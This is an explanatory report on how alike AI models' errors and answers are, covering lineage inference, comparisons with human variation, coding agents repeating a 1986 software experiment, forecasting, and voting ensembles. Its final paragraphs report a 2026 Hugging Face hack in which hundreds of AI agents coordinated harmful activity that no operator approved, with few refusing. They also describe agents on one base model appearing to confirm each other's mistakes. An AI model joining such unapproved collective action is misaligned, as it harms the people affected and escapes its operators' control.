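Models with similar scores in one answer format can also have very different scores in another. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a text version of their pattern puzzles. When the models chose from eight options, GPT-5 solved 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 56%. When they had to write the answer themselves, GPT-5 solved 60.5% of the same puzzles and Claude only 38.5%. The researchers had switched off Claude's step-by-step reasoning for these puzzles, which may explain part of the gap.

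Two models from the same family could have the same accuracy but differ in how often they guess. Suppose each answers 80 of 100 factual questions correctly. On the other 20, one guesses wrong every time, while the other guesses wrong twice and answers "I don't know" 18 times. A test that counts only correct answers would give both 80%.

A model can lower its guessing rate by answering "I don't know" more often, so a low rate does not necessarily mean that it has more knowledge. Developers can encourage such answers in post-training, so similar rates are weak evidence that two models share a base model.

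### Predicting scores from a family tree

Even if a model's lineage is undisclosed, its outputs may indicate which models it resembles. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations, treating each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. They gave every model 128 fragments of mathematical text or computer code, collected 32 continuations of each, and compared only the first four characters of each continuation to reduce the effect of differences between tokenizers.

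Let P₁ and P₂ be the shares of two models' answers that begin with a given continuation. The similarity between the models is:

similarity = ΣP₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

The sums cover all continuations of all prompts. Suppose there is only one prompt. One model continues it with "4" three-quarters of the time and "5" otherwise, while another chooses each half the time. Their similarity is 0.5 / √(0.625 × 0.5) = 0.89. The distance between them is the negative logarithm of their similarity, and a standard algorithm builds a tree from all the distances.

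Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open models and 45 closed ones. For five models with documented descent from Mistral 7B, it recovered the true tree from the mathematical prompts. With the code prompts, it got the branches right but misplaced the root. In the larger tree, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear groups, but OPT, Pythia and Falcon models were mixed together. Yax and colleagues point out that some of these models were trained on versions of the same web archive, Common Crawl. The tree can therefore reflect shared data as well as descent.

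They also used the similarities to predict scores on six benchmarks, testing the predictions on each family after fitting them to all the others. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68, and the predictions accounted for about 48% of the variation in scores. Within individual families the average correlation was 0.64, so the method did more than identify which families were strong.

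This result does not show that related models have similar capabilities, because the test excluded the model's own family and the prediction had to rely on its resemblance to models in other families. The prediction probably worked because capable models continue a mathematical argument in similar ways, whatever their origin. The scores were also not adjusted for each model's general level, so the result does not show whether the method can predict which benchmarks a model does relatively well on. Testing that would require first subtracting each model's average from its scores.

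The method also has practical limits. It places every model at the tip of a branch, although an ancestor such as Mistral 7B should sit where its descendants' branches meet. Chat services add hidden text to prompts, so their models don't all receive exactly the same prompt. Yax and colleagues could avoid this for only 14 of the 45 closed models. When Tieman and Markou ran the original code on 30 recent models, it ranked pairs by similarity in a different order than their own compression-based measure did, so how closely related two models appear can depend on the measure applied to their outputs.

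## Comparison with differences among people

An error correlation of 0.4 between two models is easier to interpret when compared with the correlation between two people who do the same work. But researchers first have to decide which AI unit to compare with a person, and few have measured people and models the same way.

### What counts as one individual

No AI unit corresponds exactly to a person.

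| AI unit | Nearest human counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Another answer sampled from the same model | The same person, asked again | A person may remember the first answer |
| A sibling model | Someone with the same education but a different job | Siblings start from identical weights, while no two people have identical brains |
| A model with a separate base | Someone with a different education | Separate bases often learn from much of the same text |

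Repeated samples from one model show variation within an individual, not among individuals. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, show how different these two kinds of variation can be. They added "even" or "only" to sentences such as "Mike can bake a cake" and asked for a rating of the person's ability from 1 to 5. The 108 human participants gave average ratings of 2.07 for the "even" sentences and 4.31 for the "only" sentences.

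Brousse and Radpour collected 20 ratings from Llama 3.3 70B for each sentence in each of four layouts of the rating scale. The model's average ratings were 1.41 and 5.00. All 2,400 of its ratings for the "only" sentences were 5, while people's ratings varied.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely answers more common, did not help. Doubling the temperature replaces the odds between two answers with their square root. If a model gives "5" a probability of 99.999% and one other rating the rest, doubling the temperature lowers the probability of "5" only to 99.7%. In a follow-up on some of the sentences, the ratings stayed almost the same at temperatures from 0 to 2.

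The experiment tested only one model, so it does not show how much several models would have differed. For questions about lineage, the fairest comparison is between one answer from each of several models and one from each of several people, because both sets then include differences between individuals as well as chance variation in each individual's answers.

### Errors in computer programs

The Eckhardt–Lee model predicts that separately written programs will usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor.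 Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and checked their outputs against those of a reference program.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, systems that use a language model to write and test software. They gave the original specification to five agent systems, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests.

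| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Observed number divided by expected number | 9.9 | 3.7 |

The expected number for the students, 127, comes from Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post comparing the two experiments. Knight and Leveson did not give this number, but it agrees with a calculation from the failure counts in their 1986 paper.

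The students' higher ratio in the last row is poor evidence that their failures overlapped more than the agents' did, because one bad program in each experiment accounts for most of the expected overlap. The worst agent program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than the other 47 combined, and pairs that include it contribute about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Removing it lowers the expected number to about 30 and leaves at least 419 observed, which raises the ratio from 3.7 to about 14. For the 13 agent programs written in Pascal, the language the students used, the ratio is 155 (419 observed against 2.7 expected).

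The pattern of shared failures is more informative. Only 21 of the agent programs failed, and Ron and colleagues' counts imply that 16 of those failed on exactly the same 419 inputs. These 16 came from more than one agent system and included programs in all three programming languages. The students' programs matched less closely, at least between universities. In Knight and Leveson's results, 90 pairs of failing programs had one program from each university. No pair failed on exactly the same inputs, and the highest error correlation was 0.59.

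Most of the agents' shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. Parts of the specification require programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agent programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The students' shared mistakes included overlooking one of the ways three points can form a straight line. Four students also compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result after rounding. Some agent programs failed on rounded angles too, which suggests that people and agents found some of the same parts of the task difficult.

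Changing the agent system made only a modest difference. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 65% of same-system pairs (34 of 52) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of different-system pairs (87 of 158). These pairs all come from the same 21 programs, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

On this task, the agents therefore repeated one another's mistakes more exactly than the students did. One specification is too little to generalise from, especially one that has been public since the 1980s and that the models may have seen in training. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data among the factors they could not separate. The agents' lower failure rate also does not show that they are more reliable than professional programmers. Shape of Code points out that later experiments with people also found much lower failure rates than Knight and Leveson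 did.

### Errors in forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares the average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If the two figures were comparable, the errors of three AI forecasters would be far more alike than those of three human forecasters.

However, the study takes the human range from a 2014 paper by Albert Mannes and colleagues, not from the same 568 questions, which were settled between 2019 and 2025. Those questions come from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. The study uses only the site's combined forecast for each question, which does not show how much individual forecasters differed.

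People would probably have a high correlation on these questions too, because surprising outcomes affect everyone's errors alike, even when the forecasts are good. Suppose that some events each have a 20% chance of happening, and that two people misjudge the chance independently, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, contributes a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to both people's errors, and each person's own misjudgement adds 0.15² = 0.0225:

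error correlation = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.0225) = 0.88

These two people share only the events they are forecasting, yet their errors correlate more strongly than the three models' errors. If they misjudged the chances by only 5 points, the correlation would be 0.98. A high correlation can therefore result from good forecasting, so 0.77 does not show that models are more alike than people.

The models in the study were less accurate than the crowd. The study uses the Brier score, the average squared error, on which 0 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The crowd scored 0.084 and the best model, Claude, scored 0.161. All three models also shared a bias toward "yes", overestimating its chance by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

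People may have had some of the same biases. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the crowd overestimated the chance of "yes" on much the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across only five topics. Both overestimated it by 25 points on technology questions, though there were just 16 of these from that period. In the later period the correlation was −0.28, but the change could easily be due to chance.

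The models made their forecasts in 2025, after many of the events, and may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Removing the 27% of questions that seemed most likely to be affected left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78. The models may also have learned the crowd's published forecasts, a problem described in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Copying the same crowd would make their answers more alike, but these models were too inaccurate to have copied it closely.

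A fairer comparison would apply one method to people and AI systems that forecast the same events. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) offers a possible method. It uses the US Survey of Professional Forecasters to measure how quickly an average forecast improves as more economists contribute. A statistical model in which every pair of economists has the same error correlation fitted the results for growth and inflation almost perfectly. Researchers could fit the same statistical model to forecasts from a panel of AI systems and compare the two correlations.

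### Errors in recognising objects

Image recognition allows a more direct comparison, because Geirhos and colleagues gave people and neural networks the same images and used the same measure, error consistency, for both. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories, such as "car" or "dog". The images were line drawings, silhouettes and "cue-conflict" images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

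The table gives results for 1,280 cue-conflict images. CORnet-S is a network whose designers modelled it on the visual system of primates.

| Pair | Average error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.07 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.71 |

The two networks made very similar mistakes, people's mistakes overlapped moderately, and a network's mistakes were almost no help in predicting which images a person would get wrong. Geirhos and colleagues also compared 16 standard networks. On all three kinds of image, the networks agreed with one another more than people did, despite being less accurate. On silhouettes, for example, people averaged 75% accuracy and the networks 54%.

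Networks from the same architecture family agreed slightly more on average, but the highest agreement on line drawings, 0.79, was between networks from different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Developers had trained all of these networks on ImageNet, so the experiment compares people with different visual experience to networks that learned from the same photographs. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' results suggest that the training data matters, since networks trained on other datasets had error consistencies with ResNet-50 as low as 0.37. That is close to the figure for two people, but the figure for people comes from cue-conflict images and the one for networks comes from ordinary photographs.

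More accurate networks did not consistently make more human-like mistakes. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made mistakes more like people's on silhouettes and less like people's on ordinary photographs, and there was no clear relationship on the other two kinds of image. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, had an error consistency of 0.08 with people on the cue-conflict images, slightly higher than that of either network in the table.

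A 2021 follow-up by Geirhos and other colleagues included networks trained on much larger datasets. Many of these made mistakes more like people's, but a substantial gap remained, and most networks still tended to make the same mistakes as one another. Both studies predate today's general-purpose models, which learn from text as well as images, so the gap may have changed.

### General ability in people and models

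People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a general factor, *g*, which they calculate in the same way as the general factor in benchmark scores. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham (2019) analysed 97 samples of people from 31 non-Western countries. On average, the first factor accounted for about 46% of the variation in test scores, which they describe as similar to Western samples.

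Figures for AI models are often higher, such as the 75% that Haznitrama and colleagues found across ten benchmarks. This seems to imply that models differ from one another mainly in overall level, while people have more varied strengths and weaknesses. If two tests each share 75% of their variation with the general factor, a model that scores one standard deviation above average on the first will typically score 0.75 standard deviations above average on the second. For a person, with 46%, it would be 0.46.

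But the share also depends on how much the members of a sample differ in overall ability. Suppose that each score is the sum of a general level, with variance G, and a part specific to the test, with variance S:

share due to the general factor = G / (G + S)

With G = 3 and S = 1, the share is 75%. If the sample's general levels were half as spread out but the models kept the same relative strengths and weaknesses, G would fall to a quarter of its value, 0.75, and the share would be 0.75 / 1.75 = 43%. A twofold difference in the spread of general levels is therefore enough to explain the whole gap between the figures for models and people.

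Samples of models often span a very wide range of ability. The human equivalent would be giving young children and adults the same tests without adjusting for age. Adults would do better on nearly everything, so the general factor would be very strong. Psychologists usually avoid this by comparing people of similar ages. In Epoch AI's analysis of benchmarks created since 2023, the general dimension accounted for only about half of the variation in models' scores, close to the human figure, though the analysis also used different tests and methods.

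The choice of tests also affects the result. Psychologists deliberately combine different kinds of task, such as vocabulary, memory and visual puzzles. Many AI benchmarks present questions as text and test overlapping academic subjects, which makes their scores more likely to rise and fall together. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave models visual puzzles, the scores were almost unrelated to the models' benchmark averages. The general factor might therefore be much weaker if models took a typical human test battery.

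Developers also train models for particular benchmarks, and a sample can contain many closely related models. Both can change the correlations between tests in ways that have no close parallel among unrelated people. A sound comparison would need to give people and models the same broad set of tests, with a similar spread of overall ability in each group and few closely related models. It could then show whether models of equal overall ability differ more or less in their strengths and weaknesses than people of equal ability do.

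### Similarity of open-ended answers

Many requests, such as for a story or advice, have no single correct answer. Variety in models' replies to these requests is different from variety in their capabilities, because two models can write nearly identical stories but be good at different things, or write very different stories equally well.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standardised creativity tests to people and a wide range of language models. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers.

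*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of comparison to 13 languages. The researchers gave 390 prompts to 23 downloadable models from five families and compared the replies with about three human answers per prompt. A separate model converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum.

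| Source of the two answers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two people | 0.657 |

Switching models added some variety, but only about half as much as replacing the model with a group of people would. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave more similar answers than people did. The other eight pairs all included one of two very small models whose writing broke down in languages other than English, which made their answers different but not useful. Models from different families were also more alike than people, so a shared base cannot be the only cause of the similarity.

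Part of the difference may come from length and style, since the models' answers were about four times as long as people's. Cutting all the answers to 500 characters hardly changed the gap between people and repeated samples from one model, but Davey and colleagues did not run this check on pairs of different models. Basque was the only language in which different models' answers were less alike than people's.

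Changing the sampling settings may not restore much variety. Davey and colleagues cite *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), an earlier study in English by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, which found that 81% of pairs of answers from the same model had a similarity above 0.7 even with settings chosen to increase diversity.

### Stable differences between models

Models can still differ from one another in consistent ways. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten downloadable models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete, funny or masculine each word seemed. Each model rated each word five times per scale, which let the researchers separate lasting differences from chance. They divided each rating into parts:

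rating = overall average + word + model + (word and model together) + chance

The "word" part is what the models' ratings have in common, such as rating "table" as more concrete than "justice". The "model" part is a model's general tendency, such as giving high ratings to everything. The combined part is how a model rates a particular word after allowing for the other two parts. Kriegmair and Wulff treat it as a measure of individuality.

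On average, agreement about words accounted for 32.1% of the variation in ratings and individuality for 16.9%. General habits and chance accounted for the rest. Individuality's share ranged from 4.8% for ratings of how positive a word is to 34.0% for ratings of how masculine or feminine it is. In simulations without individuality, the method never attributed more than 0.033% of the variation to it, so the differences are not an artifact of the method.

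Each model's deviations from the others also formed a consistent pattern. Kriegmair and Wulff used deviations on 13 scales to predict a model's deviation on the 14th. Predictions based on the model's own deviations explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variation as predictions based on another model's.

These results are compatible with Brousse and Radpour's finding that repeated samples from one model barely varied, because a model can give almost the same rating every time and still differ reliably from other models. A researcher who wants variety would therefore do better to sample several models than to sample one model many times. The average figures imply that, with chance and general habits removed, two models' ratings would correlate at about 0.66 (32.1 / (32.1 + 16.9)), so the models would mostly agree but still differ substantially.

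The ratings measure how models judge words, not what they can do, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences affect behaviour in practical tasks. The figure of 16.9% also cannot show whether models are as individual as people, because the human ratings in the study are averages over many raters. A comparable figure for people would require the original answers, ideally several from each person. The ten models include two from the Qwen3 series and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss series, so the data could also show whether models from one developer deviate from the others on the same words.

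## What happens when related models are combined or widely deployed

If related models have complementary strengths, a group of them should do better than its best member, because each can correct some of the others' errors. Combining models is therefore a practical test of how different they are. Most researchers who run this test record each model's answers to benchmark questions and then use those answers to simulate a vote.

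### Seventeen models from eight families

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, and five of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. On VQAv2, a test of short questions about photographs, the average error correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. The gap was similar on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, and on GQA, which asks how objects relate to each other. These correlations partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, so the gap is better evidence about lineage than either figure alone.

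Bugaud estimates that the 17 models were equivalent to 2.86 independent voters on VQAv2, based on a formula that uses all the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The version using only the largest eigenvalue would give 1.7.

On 2.5% of the VQAv2 questions, the most accurate model was right but a vote weighted by accuracy was wrong. Bugaud blames correlated errors in the largest family, whose five models could outvote a better one. On another 7.1% of questions, the best model was wrong and the vote scored 31%. Compared with the best model, the vote lost about 2.0 points on the first group and gained about 2.2 on the second, and its overall score (86.7%) was close to the best model's (86.3%).

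### One vote per family

Bugaud's remedy is to hold a vote within each family and then a second vote in which each family has one vote, weighted by its accuracy. If five siblings choose a wrong answer and four unrelated models choose the right one, the wrong answer wins a plain vote by five to four. With one vote per family, the right answer wins by four to one.

The same rule can do harm when the large family is the best one. Suppose the five siblings always give the same answer and are right on 90% of two-option questions, while the four unrelated models err independently. In a plain vote the siblings always win. If each family has one equal vote, the result depends on how good the other models are:

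| Accuracy of each unrelated model | Plain vote | One vote per family |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 79% |
| 71% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% |

The real models' errors were far from independent, so the differences were much smaller:

| Method | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-weighted vote of all 17 models | 86.7% | 85.9% | 64.0% |
| One vote per family | 86.6% | 85.3% | 64.2% |
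| Only the best model from each family | 86.6% | 85.1% | 64.0% |
| Softer correction for family size | 86.9% | 86.1% | 64.3% |

On VQAv2, family voting scored 26% on the questions where the ordinary vote had overruled the best model, which suggests that the mistake was not confined to one large family on most of these questions. Elsewhere, family voting turned 404 right answers into wrong ones and 375 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of 29.

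Giving each family one vote did worst on TextVQA. According to Bugaud, this happened because weak families gained influence and the Qwen2.5 family, which included the three most accurate models on that test, lost influence. The softer correction roughly halves the weight of each Qwen2.5 model instead of reducing the family to one vote, and gives more weight to families with a strong member. It beat the ordinary vote on all three tests, but by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

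Combining eight models, one from each family, worked about as well as combining all 17 on VQAv2 and GQA. On TextVQA, adding the other nine raised the score by 0.7 points, which shows that models from the same family can sometimes contribute useful differences.

### A panel of nine judges

Kohli's panel consisted of nine models from seven families, mostly from different companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The models' average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were right on 290 pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, they would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair.

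Being in the same model family explained little of this overlap. The correlation was about 0.44 for the two same-family pairs, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, and averaged 0.39 for the rest. The three most similar pairs were all between models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Two same-family pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, and the gap was larger (0.11) on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two replies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Part of that drop comes from using seven judges instead of nine, which alone would give about 2.09.

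Changing the wording, label order or temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 63% when at least one disagreed. But all nine agreed on a wrong answer for 29 pairs, which independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never do.

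Kohli also estimates that ten human answers were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges on this task. The comparison favours people because the human majority defines the correct answer, so a misconception that most people share cannot count as an error.

### Whether a vote beats the best model

A vote among models can score well below the best model when the group includes much weaker ones. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The table compares this result with the others, using plain majority votes and averages of the individual models' scores.

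| Test | Models | Average model | Best model | Majority vote | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 17 | 78.7% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| TextVQA | 17 | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.7% | 94.2% |
| GQA | 17 | 57.6% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 83.4% |
| Sentence pairs | 9 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.9% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% | 98.4% |

The vote beat the average model every time, by 4 to 13 points, but it clearly beat the best model only on TextVQA. On Kohli's three other tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. Knowing that requires marked answers to similar questions. Without them, on the Colombian law questions, the vote was a better choice than 11 of the 15 models.

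When models missed a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which explains why the vote could not recover more of the correct answers that at least one model gave. The last column of the table also overstates the models' knowledge, because some correct answers will have been guesses. But not all five of the legal questions that every model missed were fair tests. One depended on a document that the prompt left out, and Manrique and colleagues describe another as ambiguous.

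They also found that models grouped by capability more than by provider. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. However, they measured raw agreement, which is high between any two accurate models, so lineage may still affect errors.

### The ceiling on choosing among answers

The all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, limits the accuracy of any system that chooses among the models' answers. These systems include votes, routers, which pick one model for each question, and cascades, which pass difficult questions from a cheap model to a stronger one. Chen measured this limit for a pool of 67 models from 21 providers, though not all of them were run on every test.

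| Questions | Models | Best model | Ceiling | Questions every model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% | 17 of 330 |
| Programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% | 5 of 63 |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% | 0 of 130 |

The ceilings are uncertain because the counts are small. For mathematics, the true share of questions that every model misses could be from 3% to 8%. The ceilings do not apply to a system that writes a new answer from several models' drafts, since the new answer could be right when all the drafts are wrong.

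The perfect score in science is partly due to the answer format. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, every model missed 10 of 79 questions.

Even below the ceiling, it is hard to know which model to trust with a given question. On a mix of easier tests with 15 models, a selector that always chose the right model would have beaten the best single model by 4.4 points. Chen trained a router to pick a model for each question. It scored 90.6% on new questions, compared with 90.1% for the best model, which is well within the margin of error. Two more elaborate routers did worse than the best model. GPT-5-mini, given a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model. The models failed on different questions, but the wording of a question gave little indication of which model would get it right.

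### Different models or the same model again

Chen compared asking one model repeatedly with taking a vote among different models of similar ability, using six models that scored between 74% and 86.5% on MMLU-Pro. The error correlation was 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 between different models. Three different models scored 2.7 points higher on average than three answers from the best one. The advantage appeared in all 60 ways of dividing the data, but ranged from 1 to 5 points. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

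Voting helped only when the models had similar accuracy. When Chen formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models of mixed ability, the vote scored on average 10 points below the group's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on the easier tests.

Using different models has the same advantage when the models write computer programs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, asked 12 models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests and simulated votes among them. The table shows the improvement from voting as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

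| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All in one programming language | 37% | 37% |
| In at least two languages | 44% | 44% |
| All from one style of prompt | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two styles | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model had the largest effect, and changing the prompt had almost none. The expected improvement assumes that all test inputs are equally hard, so part of the shortfall comes from difficult inputs rather than shared lineage. But difficulty affects both kinds of group, so it is unlikely to explain why groups from one model did so much worse.

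According to Nogueira and colleagues, a vote among five programs raised the average chance of passing every test from 0.88 to 0.91. Both figures look high, since their counts imply that only 68% of the programs they kept passed every test. The comparisons between groups are therefore more useful than the absolute figures. No combination of models beat GPT-OSS alone, which reached 0.98. The most accurate pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97.

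Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different failures often had the same cause. For one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 faulty programs failed 16 different sets of tests. Most wrongly relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of the position of the values. Test results can therefore make programs look more varied than the reasoning behind them. Voting does not help when programs fail on identical inputs, as 16 of the agent-written programs did in the repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment.

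### When a weaker, unrelated model is worth adding

Suppose the best available model is right on a share p of two-option questions, and someone adds two weaker models that are each right on a share q. The majority differs from the best model only when both newcomers disagree with it, so:

gain = chance that only the best model is wrong − chance that only the best model is right

If all three err independently, this is (1 − p)q² − p(1 − q)², which is positive when:

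q / (1 − q) > √(p / (1 − p))

With p = 0.9, the two added models need to be more than 75% accurate if they are unrelated. If they are copies of each other, the gain is q − p, so they need to be more than 90% accurate, which is better than the best model. Two unrelated models can therefore be worth adding at an accuracy where two near-identical ones would do harm. Real models usually fall between these extremes.

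In larger groups, an added model can change the result of an unweighted vote only when the other models are almost evenly divided. Its effect on the group's accuracy therefore depends on its accuracy on those questions, which may differ from its average accuracy.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, tested ways of choosing a group from 12 models that judged whether answers to medical questions were correct. Their method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the one whose judgments provide the most information about whether an answer is correct, given the judgments of the models already chosen. To combine the judgments, they look up which verdict was usually correct when the models gave the same pattern of judgments before. A weak model can then contribute information without its judgment counting as a full vote.

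In one run the method chose GPT-5-chat (83.1% accurate), GPT-4.1 (82.2%), Qwen3-235B (77.4%), Kimi K2 (76.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (72.9%). Groups of five chosen this way had an average error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, most of which came from OpenAI. A third method, which gave more weight to avoiding similar answers, added models with accuracies of 66% and 67% early on, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

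GPT-5-chat alone was wrong about 16.9% of the time in that run, and adding four models reduced that error rate by well under one percentage point. The method also needs a large set of questions with known answers. It performed worse with all 12 models because many patterns of answers were too rare to learn from.

A weaker unrelated model is therefore most likely to be worth adding when it is not much less accurate than the best model, its errors differ from the group's on questions that divide the group, and the user has enough examples with known answers to decide how much weight to give its answers. Choosing diverse models that are equally accurate is safer. Tieman and Markou selected diverse groups that made about a tenth fewer wrong majority decisions than other groups of similar accuracy. The members of the diverse groups were also all wrong on the same question slightly less often,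 by 0.39 questions per 100.

### Evidence from deployed systems

When many organisations use similar models, a person whom one system fails may find that the alternatives fail them too. In 2023 Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined deployed systems that classified text, images and speech, and found cases across 11 datasets that every available model misclassified. When one model improved, it mostly corrected errors on cases that another model already classified correctly, so these shared failures seldom became much rarer. In a separate analysis of skin-disease images, the researchers found racial disparities in the models' combined outcomes that did not appear in human judgements.

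That study examined how real products performed on test datasets, so it did not measure harm to customers. It also predates today's general-purpose models and did not isolate shared lineage as the cause. The more recent hiring results, in which applicants could be rejected everywhere, came from a simulation based on models' ratings of résumés rather than employers' decisions.

There is little evidence from more recent deployments. *Scaling Sameness*, by the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, argues that AI agents built on one foundation model could all make the same mistake while appearing to confirm one another's work. It describes this risk as largely theoretical as of mid-2025. The newer evidence it cites is the leaderboard study of correlated errors, which used benchmarks rather than deployed groups of agents.

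Tieman and Markou cite one real event, a 2026 hack of Hugging Face in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few agents refused to take part. The hack shows that many agents can misbehave together outside a simulation. But it concerns the agents' willingness more than their ability, and there was no comparison group of unrelated agents. A field test of shared failures in ability would have to follow the same people or cases through several organisations and establish which model each one used.
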